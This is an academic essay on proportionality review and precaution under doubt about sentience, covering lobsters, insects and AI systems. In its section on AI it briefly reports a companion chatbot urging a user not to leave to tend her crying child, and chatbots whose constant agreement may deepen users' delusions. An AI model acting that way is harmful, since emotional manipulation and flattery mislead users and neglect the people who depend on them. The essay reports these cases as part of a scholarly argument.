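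Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, replies in *Proportionality* (2012) that there is a common scale. Judges compare the social importance of the benefit that a law adds with the social importance of preventing the harm it adds. In the *Beit Sourik* case (2004), his court compared the army's route for the separation barrier with one that would harm Palestinian villagers less, rather than weighing Israel's security against the villagers' lives. It found that the small gain in security from the army's route did not justify the much greater harm to the villagers. Alexy's answer is similar, but his common measure is importance from the point of view of the constitution.

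These replies work best when a legal system already contains a good deal of guidance on what matters. German law gives judges plenty of guidance on the importance of a trade or a religion. It also recognizes that animals matter, but not how much a lobster matters compared with a pig.

Virgílio Afonso da Silva, in *Comparing the Incommensurable* (2011), argues that things can be compared without a common scale. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if nobody can rank them. Friendship and money share no unit, but losing a lifelong friend is plainly worse than losing a pound. Judges need only compare a particular loss with a particular gain, rather than rank religion against animal welfare in general. When one is severe and the other slight, they can usually rank them.

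This seems to me the better reply, but it doesn't settle cases where both losses are serious and neither is clearly worse. Timothy Endicott, in *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), accepts that judges sometimes have to decide such cases without a common scale, but asks whether there is good reason to give them that job. Alexy's approach partly meets this concern by leaving the choice to the legislature when the losses are too close to rank.

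Judges who use the test often claim less for it than its critics suppose. In *McCloy* (2015), four judges of Australia's High Court acknowledged that the last stage requires a value judgement. In *Revisiting Proportionality* (2024), Kirk explains that the main argument for the test in Australia is that its structure makes reasoning more transparent and somewhat less subjective. Kirk, a judge, sees some merit in two High Court judges' criticisms of the test but would not abandon it.

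Dropping the last stage would not remove the problem either. Western Australia banned betting exchanges, which let people bet on a horse to lose, because it is easier to dishonestly make a horse lose than win. The High Court struck down the ban in 2008 as unnecessary because Tasmania regulated an exchange instead. The judges admitted that they were trying to measure "something of an imponderable", and Kirk notes that they did not examine in detail how well Tasmania's rules worked. A lobster-boat owner who proposed Rule A, the stunning requirement, as an alternative to Rule B, the ban on sales, would be asking for the same kind of estimate.

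### Comparing a loss with suffering that may not exist

A neuroscientist might want to operate on fifty crayfish without an anaesthetic because the drug would distort the recordings. A judge weighing the research against the animals' suffering would have to answer three easily confused questions: whether the crayfish feel anything, how bad the operation is for them if they do, and how that harm compares with the value of the research.

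A judge can weigh the harm of experiments on crayfish against their benefits even when it is uncertain whether crayfish feel anything. The judge can first assume that they suffer. On that assumption, repeating a well-known result would hardly justify operating on them, but a project likely to lead to a treatment for a crippling disease might. The judge can then ask how far the doubt about their sentience weakens the case for protecting them. The medical benefit should also be discounted for uncertainty, because the research may not produce a treatment. Discounting only the crayfish's pain would unfairly favour the scientist.

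Religious freedom is different because, as the German court held in the case of the Muslim butcher, the state may not judge whether a belief is correct. A believer who cannot follow a religious rule loses freedom whether or not the belief is true, so the court has no reason to discount that loss. If a religion required its members to boil a crab alive, Rule A would certainly restrict their freedom, but the crab might not be able to suffer. Rule A might then fail against them even if it would succeed against a restaurant, where the risk to the crab is the same.

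The critics' case is strongest on the question of how bad the harm is. Birch discusses this question in *The Edge of Sentience*, where he rejects a proposal by some of his colleagues to judge public policy by WELLBYs, years of life adjusted for well-being. Researchers measure human well-being largely with questionnaires, which an animal cannot fill in. They would also have to decide whether a dog's WELLBY is worth one human WELLBY or seven, and whether to adjust for how fast an animal seems to experience its life. Many rules are possible, and there is too little reason to prefer any of them.

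Da Silva's reply helps little here, because even a rough ranking requires some idea of how intense the pain is. A judge who assumes that crayfish feel pain still doesn't know whether the operation causes them agony or a dull ache. The extreme cases remain easy, since a court can reject the pointless experiment even if the pain is mild. But between the extremes, more cases are impossible to rank for crayfish than for macaques.

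### Birch's case against cost-benefit analysis

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst values every outcome of a policy in one currency and multiplies each value by the outcome's probability. In his paper on pandemics, Birch gives three reasons for not letting such an analysis decide how to manage a major risk. He would let a panel see the results but not treat them as the answer. Each reason also bears on proportionality, though not with the same force.

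Birch's first reason is that the range of reasonable probabilities is often too wide. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's scientific advisers modelled a "reasonable worst-case scenario" without saying how likely it was, because they didn't think the data supported a number. Birch sees no good reason to base policy on the personal estimates an analyst could have asked them for. When evidence is scant, such estimates mostly reflect what the experts already believed, including their values.

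A court avoids most of this difficulty because it can call the evidence for sentience "plausible" without assigning a number. But the difficulty returns when the evidence is near the boundary between two grades. Under the weight formula, a moderately burdensome rule for crabs passes if their sentience is "plausible" and fails if it is merely "not evidently false". A judge choosing between these grades may rely on the same prior beliefs as the scientist.

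The second reason is that people reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk. Health economists count benefits in QALYs, years of life adjusted for their quality. Given a choice between 4 QALYs for certain and an even chance of 10 or none, a standard analysis ranks the gamble higher because it averages 5 QALYs. Birch thinks that choosing the certain 4 is not irrational, and that deciding whose attitude to risk should count is itself a value judgement.

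Doubt about sentience makes this problem worse. Suppose a fund can spare either 4,000 pigs or 10,000 lobsters a painful death, that the chance of lobsters being sentient is one in two, and that a lobster's pain would matter as much as a pig's. Choosing the lobsters is better on average, because the expected number of animals spared pain is 5,000 rather than 4,000. If lobsters were known to be sentient but the fund's stunner worked on a random half of them, about 5,000 would benefit, with little risk of a much lower number. But if the doubt is about whether lobsters are sentient, the fund helps either all 10,000 or none, and including more lobsters doesn't reduce the risk of helping none. Proportionality review doesn't tell a judge how cautious to be about that risk, so the judge's own attitude to risk can decide the case without anyone noticing.

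Birch's third reason is that values conflict and no justified common unit covers them all. He doubts that quality-adjusted life years can measure both the schooling children lost in the pandemic and the lives school closures saved. The total would also leave out the possible injustice of making children sacrifice so much for older people. This objection counts against the balancing stage in particular. A court compares two measures by a single aim when it asks whether stunning would protect lobsters as well as a ban, but it faces the conflict Birch describes when it asks whether the protection is worth a fisherman's livelihood.

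However, Birch thinks there are many ways to resolve such conflicts, each giving the values different weights, so he prefers the term "value conflict" to "value incommensurability". He worries about what he calls the "tyranny of expert values", in which advisers build their own weighting into their advice and no democratic process examines it.

Birch's doubt that ethicists have special knowledge of how to weigh values also applies to judges, though judges publish their reasons and the losing side can often appeal. Birch's third reason therefore supports letting a legislature or a citizens' panel do most of the balancing, with judges correcting only clear mistakes, more than it supports rejecting balancing. The German court comes close to this by using the last stage against parliament with restraint.

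### Rights as trumps

The other objection to balancing would remain even if judges could weigh interests perfectly. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin describes individual rights as trumps over collective goals. On this view, a government may not silence a speaker merely because the public would be somewhat better off. If judges can set a right aside whenever the public gains enough, the protection it gives depends on how much others would benefit from overriding it. An ordinary interest already has that much protection, so the right adds nothing. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Jürgen Habermas similarly regards rights as a firewall against policy arguments, and thinks the firewall collapses once judges treat rights as values to weigh.

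Alexy can reply that, on his scale, a right's resistance rises as the interference becomes more serious, so hardly any public benefit can justify the worst interferences. Barak distinguishes what a right covers from how far the law protects it in a given case. A restriction reduces the protection but leaves the right intact, and the state must justify the gap between the two each time.

Mattias Kumm, in *Political Liberalism and the Structure of Rights* (2007), grants Dworkin more. He agrees that some reasons should never count against a right, however many people share them, and argues that a court can exclude them when it examines the law's aim. The German court did this when it struck down a marriage ban that rested only on religious morality. Kumm also accepts that some limits are absolute. In most other disputes, he thinks a right entitles its holder to a justification that stands up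 to scrutiny. He thus accepts the half of Urbina's dilemma on which balancing is ordinary moral reasoning, and treats that as a strength.

Dworkin's view is closer to balancing than the trump metaphor suggests, because he lets a right give way to protect someone else's right, to prevent a catastrophe, or even to secure a clear and major public benefit. But the difference still matters a great deal for animals, who fare worse when only people hold trumps than they do under balancing. If religious freedom is a trump and animal welfare is only a collective goal, the Belgian believers should have won their case however certain it was that sheep suffer. A defender of animals who likes Dworkin's argument therefore has a strong reason to claim rights for animals as well.

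### Putting animals on the rights side

In *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights*, the legal scholar Saskia Stucki (2020) distinguishes two meanings of animal rights. Simple rights are the weak ones that a lawyer could arguably extract from existing welfare laws, and fundamental rights are the strong ones that she thinks future law ought to grant. If Rule A became law, a lawyer might say that each lobster had a simple right to a stunner, but the next parliament could repeal the rule. A fundamental right would normally come with what lawyers call an immunity, which makes the right harder for others to remove.

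The structure of such rights does not exclude lobsters. Stucki points out that a claim right consists of someone else's duty, so its holder need not do anything. But on one of the two main theories of rights, a right protects an interest of its holder. If lobsters feel nothing, it is hard to say what interest a right to be stunned would protect. A legislature could grant the right anyway, just as Britain's gave all decapods legal status on uneven evidence.

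A few courts have moved in this direction. Judges in Argentina and Colombia extended habeas corpus, a remedy against unlawful detention, to captive animals, although a later ruling reversed the Colombian decision. The Supreme Court of India went further in 2014 and interpreted the constitutional right to life to include animals. But the Indian judges still allowed taking an animal's life "out of human necessity", in a passage quoted by Baltzer (2024) in *Beyond Human Rights*, so the right can be weighed against human needs and does not automatically override them.

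In *Animals and the Constitution* (2025), Adenitire and Fasel propose a constitution built on respect for the interests of all sentient beings a state governs. They keep proportionality but would rethink it for animals, along with fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. According to the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law, their examples include court rulings on the rights of wild animals in Ecuador, a Swiss popular vote on rights for primates and a proposed bill of rights for animals in Finland.

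The stages of review work quite differently once an animal has the right. In the usual case, the necessity stage protects the fishmonger, because the state has to choose the measure that burdens him least. If the lobster has the right, the state has to explain why anyone may boil it alive when a gentler way of killing it would put the same meal on the table. A court that regarded the price of a stunner as a minor matter could condemn live boiling there, without weighing lobster pain against human pleasure at all. (Since restaurants are private businesses, it would also have to find that the state has a duty to protect lobsters from them.)

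A court would still have to balance interests when judging Rule B. No method of killing spares the animal's life, so if the right covered life as well as suffering, the court would have to decide whether people's wish to eat lobster and a fishing crew's need to earn a living justify the killing.

Cochrane (2026), in *In defence of sentient rights*, welcomes conflicts between human and animal rights. He holds that all sentient beings have equal moral worth and basic rights, and that a fair balance will sometimes go against the humans. He cites a case in Nepal in which religious freedom did not extend to animal sacrifice. He presents his scheme as an ideal to work towards and doesn't expect any society to adopt it all at once.

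Rights theorists disagree about who should have rights. Cochrane and Adenitire use sentience as the criterion. Fasel (2026), in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, would instead grant legal rights by species, partly because theories based on sentience exclude some human beings. Cochrane accepts that a few people who have permanently lost all consciousness would have no fundamental rights of their own. Under Fasel's approach, a court does not have to examine each individual, which is useful when a patient cannot respond. The approach does not help with lobsters, because the doubt about sentience applies to the whole species.

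### Whether consensus sets the standard too low

In *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, a commentary on Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, Adenitire praises the book's rigour and its effect on British law but objects to how Birch reaches his recommendations. Adenitire argues that seeking principles everyone can accept risks a minimal standard of protection, and that Birch lowers the standard further by including academics who deny that animals have any moral status. Adenitire considers a rights-based standard more robust but concedes that governments are less likely to adopt it.

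The charge is fair against Birch's starting point, the duty to avoid gratuitous suffering, but less fair against the measures a panel may base on that duty, such as the ban on octopus farming that Birch supports.

Birch still limits how far society should follow a panel in protecting animals. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont imagines a citizens' panel that studies the evidence and recommends compulsory veganism. Birch answers that deferring to such a panel would never be appropriate, because the law it recommends is so far from any existing consensus. He would allow panels to add members who speak for animals, but he wouldn't require it. "We start from where we are", he writes, and the choice to protect more beings has to come from people. Adenitire could reply that the purpose of a right is to protect a being even when people choose not to.

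In *Ethics for a large sentient world* (2026), Birch holds that sentience brings at least a right not to be harmed without adequate justification. This is already close to the right that Kumm describes. But because of insects, Birch rejects a robust right for every sentient being, meaning one that human interests cannot easily override.

Evidence that insects may be sentient has grown. Bees selectively groom an antenna that a hot probe has touched. Researchers gave fruit flies receptors for capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. The flies rubbed and pulled at their mouthparts after sipping it, and those raised on food containing it starved. Birch regards insects as sentience candidates. Yet people kill them in vast numbers with insecticides, including those on the nets that protect children from malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

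The philosopher Angie Pepper thinks rights can be robust even if they are sometimes overridden. In *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (2026), she argues that rights often conflict, and that a child's interest in not catching malaria is serious enough to override an insect's right. She thinks the insect is still wronged, and that people who use mosquito nets acquire a duty to look for alternatives. She objects to theories that write every exception into the right itself, because the right then disappears whenever an exception applies, and nobody owes the victim anything.

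Birch (2026), in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, replies that a single mosquito or aphid rarely poses more than a minor risk to anyone, and that only the whole population is dangerous. If people may kill each insect because of the harm the population does, they are not treating any insect as the holder of a robust right, and nobody would accept such reasoning about human beings.

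Birch's argument is convincing against a right that overrides competing interests. It is weaker against Pepper's conclusion that people who cause justified harm should keep looking for ways to avoid it. A legislature could impose that duty without deciding whether a mosquito can be wronged.

### Trumps and doubtful status

Anyone who wants to give beings of doubtful status rights that nothing can outweigh has to explain how the doubt affects those rights. One answer is that it doesn't. Baltzer would give invertebrates the benefit of the doubt until scientists show to a reasonable degree of certainty that they are not sentient. She expects no great harm if the law respects the supposed rights of a species that turns out to feel nothing. That is plausible for a right to be stunned before being killed, but not for a right that nothing can outweigh. If mosquitoes had such a right but felt nothing,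 children would die of malaria without any benefit to the mosquitoes.

The right could also be made weaker as doubt about sentience grows, but a large enough opposing interest could then override it, making it a weight rather than a trump. A legislature could avoid this by setting a threshold of evidence and granting the full right to every being above it. Lobsters might then have an absolute right not to be boiled alive while king prawns had none, and the difference would depend on how one panel of scientists read a few experiments. The more the right can override, the higher the threshold has to be, so setting the threshold brings back the weighing that trumps were meant to replace.

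Kumm's version works better because it excludes certain reasons but still lets others outweigh the right. A law could forbid exposing a sentience candidate to a risk of severe pain for amusement or to save a trivial expense. Applying it would not require estimating how likely lobsters are to feel, and people would lose very little by obeying it even if lobsters feel nothing. The law would rule out boiling a lobster alive as a spectacle, and perhaps boiling one alive to save the few seconds it takes to kill it with a knife first. It would leave open whether people may catch and eat lobsters.

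## Where the comparison with courts breaks down

When a precaution requires people to give up more than an amusement or a trivial sum of money, a legislature has to weigh that loss against a benefit that may not exist. Courts have little practice in this because they rarely face status uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a being has any interests at all.

### A benefit that may be zero

Courts sometimes uphold measures that may prove useless. If virginiamycin in animal feed had been harmless, the EU's ban would have saved nobody. But hospital patients certainly had an interest in their health, so the judges could say why the aim mattered before anyone knew whether the ban would achieve it. A court reviewing Rule A, the stunning requirement, can't be sure that the rule's aim matters to any crab.

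One could reply that an unnecessary rule is wasted whatever the reason. A legislature has the same odds of doing some good whether it acts on a 30% chance that an antibiotic is dangerous or a 30% chance that crabs are sentient. But equal odds don't settle how much it should fear ignoring a being that can suffer (under-attribution) compared with protecting one that can't (over-attribution).

Żuradzki (2020), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, thinks that supporters of precaution take for granted that a possible harm counts for much more than the benefits lost by preventing it. He considers research on substitutes for living human brains, such as neural organoids, which are pieces of human nerve tissue grown in a laboratory. If a regulator allows the research and the organoids have a high moral status, they suffer serious harm while society gains. If it bans the research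 and they have no such status, the ban protects nobody and society loses the benefits. He argues that anyone who wants a ban even when the harm is very unlikely must explain why that harm should count for so much more than the lost benefits.

He mentions one possible explanation, that an animal-welfare expert's job may be to consider only the animals. This might justify an expert's advice, but not a court's decision, since a court has to consider both sides.

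For simplicity, Żuradzki leaves out the option of limiting the research instead of banning it, which is the kind of option a proportionality test is meant to find. Birch proposes that if an organoid is a sentience candidate, any research on it should at least go through ethical review, as animal research does. If the organoid feels nothing, a review wastes much less than a ban.

Birch leans towards caution because he thinks under-attributing sentience tends to do more harm than over-attributing it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that we can't know this without knowing how often each mistake occurs and how bad it is, which depends on the science in dispute. Even if all insects are sentient, it doesn't follow that harming a billion of them is worse than harming one person.

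In *The varieties of precaution*, a 2026 commentary on Birch's book, Żuradzki asks for a justification of the priority that is more sensitive to the field in question. This is reasonable because the losses from over-attribution vary so much. Under Rule A, the loss is mostly money spent on equipment, but with AI systems it could be far greater.

### A being that cannot contradict the evidence

Courts rely on the parties to expose each other's mistakes, but a lobster can't dispute what experts say about it, whether they exaggerate its suffering or miss it.

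The law already has ways to protect people who can't speak. For patients who are unresponsive after a brain injury, Birch proposes that doctors read any sign of pain as they would in a conscious patient and give pain relief. Doctors can do this because they know what such signs mean in other humans, but nobody has comparable knowledge of lobsters.

An advocate could at least get the lobster's case into court. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, points out that corporations, foundations and states have legal personhood although they are not conscious. He proposes placing advanced AI systems inside companies under human control, without deciding whether the systems feel anything. The same reasoning would let a legislature give lobsters a representative before anyone had settled whether they are sentient. But a lobster's lawyer could not ask the lobster what it wants,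 as a company's lawyer can ask the directors, and would have to rely on the same disputed experiments as everyone else.

Citizens' panels have a similar problem. Vera-Espinoza and Esquivel-Marín, in another 2026 commentary, argue that panels are likely to favour their own species, even when the animals are undoubtedly sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect that adding members to speak for animals, as Birch would allow, would at best partly correct this bias.

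AI systems pose the opposite difficulty, because a chatbot can testify at length but its testimony proves little. Kaczmarek's *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put language models through simulated psychotherapy, and some of the models described their training as a traumatic childhood with strict parents. The models had learned from human writing, so they could have produced such stories without feeling anything. Birch likewise advises discounting any sign of sentience that a system may have learned to imitate. A court that heard a chatbot's complaint would therefore still depend on experts to judge whether it reflected any feeling.

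### Certain costs and doubtful benefits

The owner of a lobster boat can prove what Rule B, the ban on sales, would cost him, and under German law the state needs firmer evidence as that cost rises. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find a similar idea in the philosopher John Stuart Mill. They read him as recommending a different kind of caution from Birch's, in which the state should restrict liberty only when it has enough reason to believe that an action would harm another sentient being. If there is weak evidence that fish feel pain when caught, Birch's caution supports a proportionate restriction on fishing, while Mill's supports allowing fishing until the evidence improves. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason always to prefer one kind to the other.

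However, losses that are certain are often easier to put right than harms that are only possible. A legislature that knows the price of a stunner can help restaurants pay for it, and it can compensate the boat owner for at least part of his loss, but nobody can compensate a crab that has already suffered in boiling water.

This reply is less useful when a precaution affects much more than one trade. Robert Long, in *Dangers on both sides*, argues that treating chickens well has few downsides even if they turn out not to matter morally, but that mistakes about AI carry significant risks in both directions. Kaczmarek argues that under-attribution could do graver harm to AI systems, but that harm from over-attribution is more likely and has already begun. She cites a survey in which AI researchers put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 at 1%, and the chance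 of one by 2034 at 25%. The risks she describes include these:

- People may give machines the care that others need. One user told the companion chatbot Replika that she had to attend to her crying child, and it answered, "No, please don't go." According to some reports, soldiers have been reluctant to use mine-clearing robots because they felt sorry for them.
- Regulators may restrict research that makes AI safer. Researchers retrain AI systems and delete those that act dangerously, which might be seriously wrong if the systems could suffer.
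- People may trust a machine with moral decisions, or blame it for their own.

Kaczmarek also points to reports of people with delusions about chatbots, including a man who believed a company had murdered a conscious being inside its software. She acknowledges that people can have delusions about almost anything, although a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user may make them worse.

These reports are better evidence against believing that a chatbot is a person than against taking precautions. Nobody in them was following a welfare rule, and a developer could try to avoid distress-like states in a system without telling users that the system loves them. The risk to safety research is more relevant, because the precaution itself would cause the harm. Kaczmarek notes that Jeff Sebo and Robert Long think the conflict may not be real, because AI systems might learn oppressive habits from people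 who treat them oppressively.

She thinks it would be consistent with caution to avoid joining a neural network to a living organism that can feel pain, if this might create a new being that suffers. But she suggests that halting the development of language models merely because nobody can rule out self-awareness could be disproportionate. Her argument thus supports using proportionality, as long as both too little and too much precaution count as mistakes.

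### Doubt that may never lift

A court that upholds a temporary rule usually expects people to know more when the rule comes up for renewal. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, sees little reason to expect this with AI. Scientists have learned what they know about consciousness from living organisms. According to global workspace theory, for example, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts. Experiments on people may support the theory, but they can't show whether broadcasting would also produce consciousness in a computer or does so only in a living body.

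McClelland calls this limit an "epistemic wall". He thinks scientists can still estimate how likely an octopus is to be conscious, because it is a living organism like us. He contrasts this with an imagined AI system that works on the same principles as today's and has every proposed marker of consciousness. He holds that the evidence would justify no level of confidence either way about this system, not even a tentative estimate such as a 30% chance that it is conscious.

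This leads to a problem for proportionate precautions:

1. To be proportionate, a precaution has to match the risk.
2. Matching it requires some estimate of how likely the system is to be sentient, since a bare possibility is not enough.
3. Sentience requires consciousness, and nobody can estimate how likely this system is to be conscious.
4. Nobody can therefore say which precaution would be proportionate.

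Birch's category of investigation priorities doesn't solve this, because it is meant for cases where more research could help. McClelland sees no sign of such progress for AI, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

The two European legal models differ when there is no estimate of the probability that a system is conscious. On Alexy's scale, the claim that the system is conscious would count as "not evidently false", so a legislature could adopt a precaution that burdens developers only lightly. Under EU law, a purely hypothetical risk justifies no measure. A legislature using Alexy's scale can therefore choose a precaution without a probability. But its choice would depend almost entirely on the burden on developers, and it would have to treat alike all machines whose consciousness it could not rule out, which concedes most of McClelland's point.

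McClelland's own solution is to avoid building systems with states that would feel good or bad if the systems were conscious. In his August 2026 paper, he explains why he would not protect such systems instead. Protecting all of them could waste resources on a very large number of machines with little chance of being conscious. Protecting only those that are likely to be conscious would require the missing estimate of how likely each one is to be conscious. He also rejects an older proposal to avoid building any AI system whose consciousness is uncertain, because experts disagree about which systems those are. Some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, and others don't.

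Forbidding developers to build a system avoids the question of how to treat it, but the ban could be a severe restriction. McClelland accepts that his proposal would have a serious downside if advanced AI turned out to need states of this kind, and he leaves it to critics to show that it does. A German court applying Alexy's epistemic law would instead expect the state to justify the ban with reliable evidence. The proposal may also come too late for some systems. McClelland mentions research that found "functional emotions" in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, though he doubts that such studies have yet shown whether a model has the relevant states.

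Lobsters already exist, so people can't avoid creating them. For animals, the nearest equivalent to not creating them is Birch's proposed ban on octopus farming, which would stop farms from breeding octopuses.

Review dates are more useful for animals than for AI, because the evidence about animals can improve without becoming proof. A few good experiments on penaeid shrimps could make them sentience candidates and change what the law should do. For AI, a review could check whether researchers have found a better test for states that would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. McClelland considers identifying such states a difficult but ordinary scientific problem.

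### Mistakes that repeat

A court that misjudges one factory's fumes may still be right about the next factory's. Suppose a legislature bans ten unrelated chemicals, each with a 30% chance of being toxic. The chance that all ten bans are useless is less than 3%. If it instead passes ten rules to protect crabs, and crabs have a 30% chance of being sentient, the chance that all ten rules are useless is 70%, because they all depend on crabs being sentient.

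The same mistake could affect other animals. Birch gives particular weight to behaviour that suggests an animal is weighing risks against opportunities. Hermit crabs balance the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to leave. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, without being conscious. If they are right, all the cases for animal sentience that rely on such behaviour weaken together. Birch's case for fish and adult insects relies partly on particular brain regions, and would weaken if consciousness depends instead on connections across the brain, as several leading theories suggest.

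Failures to recognise sentience are repeated in the same way. In an article for Oxford University Press (2024), Birch writes that until the 1980s, surgeons routinely operated on newborn babies without anaesthesia because they doubted that newborns could feel pain and worried about the risks of the drugs. Researchers then found that operating without anaesthesia caused massive stress responses, which did lasting damage to the babies' development, and that operating with it was far safer. This evidence and a public outcry changed the practice.

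The history of newborn surgery is a good argument for precaution, but the case for giving babies anaesthesia depended heavily on harm that researchers could measure. They could show that surgery was safer with anaesthesia without first proving that newborns felt pain. When a crab is boiled alive, researchers have no later harm to measure because the crab dies.

A legislature can reduce the risk of repeated mistakes by protecting several kinds of animal on different kinds of evidence. It should also be more careful about adding costly rules for the same animal, because having ten rules for crabs instead of one doesn't make the legislature any safer from being wrong about crabs.

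### Very large numbers

When judges balance interests, they mostly compare the kinds of interest involved, such as health and trade, and how severely each is affected. They don't usually add up small gains to many people until the total outweighs one person's serious loss. They do sometimes consider numbers. The German court noted how many COVID-19 patients were in intensive care, and it rejected the cash-on-delivery ban partly because so few shipments came back.

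In a commentary on Birch's 2017 paper, Brown, who studies fish behaviour, proposed instead that the estimated impact of a risk should increase with the number of animals involved. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show how large that increase could be. There are about 10 quintillion (10^19) insects. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and moral concern were proportional to that capacity, insects would together matter as much as 10 trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population.

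Discounting for doubt would not change the result much. Even if insects had only a 10% chance of having this capacity, a panel that represented every species in proportion would have about a hundred members for insects to each one for humans. The two authors assume that an ordinary panel would never choose to demolish London to save the insects and other animals that die there each year, but they complain that Birch's principles don't explain why this would be disproportionate. One is tempted to conclude that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather change the principles.

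The courts' reluctance to add everything up is useful here. According to Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare*, the probability of sentience is relatively low and vague for the most abundant wild animals. The largest totals therefore rest on some of the weakest evidence, and a small change in a guess about insect sentience could outweigh everything known about people.

Ignoring numbers would be a mistake too. Stunning crabs at a plant that kills a million a year could prevent far more suffering than stunning lobsters at a restaurant that sells six. A court can recognise this by comparing the number of animals that suffer the same kind of harm, without calculating a total for all species.

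### Discounting or a threshold

A legislature that is unsure whether a being is sentient has two main options. It can multiply the possible harm by the probability of sentience, or it can count the harm in full if sentience is a realistic possibility. Sebo finds both more plausible than a principle that lets people treat a being as non-sentient whenever they are unsure.

Discounting and precaution often agree. On either approach, doctors should have sedated Kate Bainbridge, because even a small chance of suffering like hers outweighed the drawbacks of sedation. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that precaution is a distinct approach only if it sometimes recommends giving up more than the expected loss. For example, it might recommend giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, which is an expected loss of 5.

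Suppose a legislature is considering one rule on stunning crabs and another on stunning king prawns. The numbers below are invented, and they measure cost and suffering in a common unit, though Birch doubts that such a unit exists. The prawn rule would prevent more suffering because it covers many more animals.

| | Crabs | King prawns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule | 40 | 40 |
| Suffering prevented if the animals are sentient | 100 | 5,000 |
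| Probability of sentience | 30% | 2% |
| Expected suffering prevented | 30 | 100 |
| Result of discounting | No rule | Rule |
| Result of requiring a realistic possibility | Rule | No rule |

If the legislature discounts, it protects only the prawns. If it requires a realistic possibility and sets the bar between 2% and 30%, it protects only the crabs. (Birch's own approach is less rigid than this.)

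The discounted case for the prawn rule depends on a probability of 2%, which nobody could defend. At 0.5%, the expected benefit would fall to 25 and the rule would fail. The threshold avoids this false precision, but it gives a crab with a 30% chance of sentience the same weight as one that certainly feels. This is acceptable for a measure that imposes little burden but much harder to justify for Rule B. The threshold also gives the prawns no protection, however many of them there are.

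Much then depends on where the threshold lies and who sets it. In *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), Lakhany argues that Birch's framework can't be neutral between theories of consciousness and still guide action. Lakhany says that Birch accepts biopsychism, the view that all living organisms are conscious, as a reasonable position, but excludes plants and single-celled organisms by requiring evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. Keeping that requirement means taking a side in the dispute Birch meant to avoid, but dropping it would make every living thing a sentience candidate, and the framework could no longer guide action.

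Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read the book differently, saying that Birch places biopsychism outside the range of reasonable disagreement because he regards it as mere speculation. They ask why he doesn't also call theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain speculative, so on their reading he still has to defend where he draws the line. *Sentience and society*, another commentary, objects that the framework takes too little account of the values that enter the science itself.

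In early December 2026, the journal *Animal Sentience* listed 21 commentaries on Birch's summary of the book, including those by Lakhany and Żuradzki, but no reply from Birch.

Lakhany's argument is a serious problem for a framework that promises neutrality, but less of one for a legislature. Courts aren't neutral among all theories of what causes harm. The EU courts, for example, require scientific indications of a risk. A legislature could adopt a similar standard for sentience and defend it by pointing out that people can check experiments and argue about them in public. A biopsychist could still reject the standard, but would know what it was and why the legislature had chosen it.

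## Giving reasons outside courts

Most decisions about crabs and lobsters will never come before a judge. A civil servant puts off new guidance on slaughter, a university lets a crayfish experiment go ahead, or a restaurant chain decides against buying stunners, and nobody has the standing or the money to sue. If these people are to explain their decisions, the pressure to do so has to come from outside the courts.

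### The culture of justification

In 1994, as apartheid was ending in South Africa, the lawyer Etienne Mureinik described the country's interim constitution as a bridge from a "culture of authority" to a "culture of justification". The government would now have to lead by the strength of its case for each decision, rather than relying on force and obedience as the old state had.

In a second article, discussed at length in Klaaren's *Human Rights & South African Constitutionalism* (2014), Mureinik imagined a constitutional right to nutrition. Judges would not design the food programme, but they would strike it down if the government could not show "a sincere and rational effort to eradicate starvation". If a government bought a nuclear submarine before providing the education it owed, and claimed that the resulting wealth would trickle down to the poor, it would have to defend that economic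 claim where others could challenge it.

Scholars disagree about who must uphold the culture of justification. Kai Möller, in *Justifying the culture of justification*, reads Mureinik as giving the main role to the courts, because Mureinik called the Bill of Rights the bridge's "chief strut". Klaaren thinks the idea also binds Parliament and independent institutions, since the obedience Mureinik attacked ran through government offices, private bodies and individuals. Klaaren's reading seems better for practical purposes, because if officials gave reasons only when sued, most of their decisions would still rest on authority.

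Cohen-Eliya and Porat (2013), in *Is Proportionality Culturally Based?*, argue that proportionality has spread around the world because it suits a culture in which the state must justify everything it does. They also point out that Prussian courts developed the test when people had no constitutional rights to rely on. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the test for animals, although Prussian property owners, unlike animals, could go to court.

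In *Institutionalising Socratic Contestation*, Kumm compares judges to Socrates, who annoyed powerful Athenians by asking whether they had good reasons for their claims. Kumm treats the proportionality test as a checklist for such questioning that can be used without a grand theory. When Britain's Royal Navy dismissed sailors for being gay, the government argued that their presence would damage morale and fighting power. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights asked how serious the problem was and whether a code of conduct would have dealt with it, and they ruled for the sailors.

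An official whose decision no court will review can still ask herself the same questions. She has to write down what the decision is for, what evidence supports it, why she rejected milder and stronger options, and who loses, then publish this where opponents can reply. Custom alone, such as having always boiled the animals, is not a reason. But she does not have to reach the one right answer, since, as Möller stresses, a policy can be wrong and still be reasonable. She could decide against Rule A, the stunning requirement, and meet the standard if a fair-minded opponent could respect her case.

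### Animal experiments

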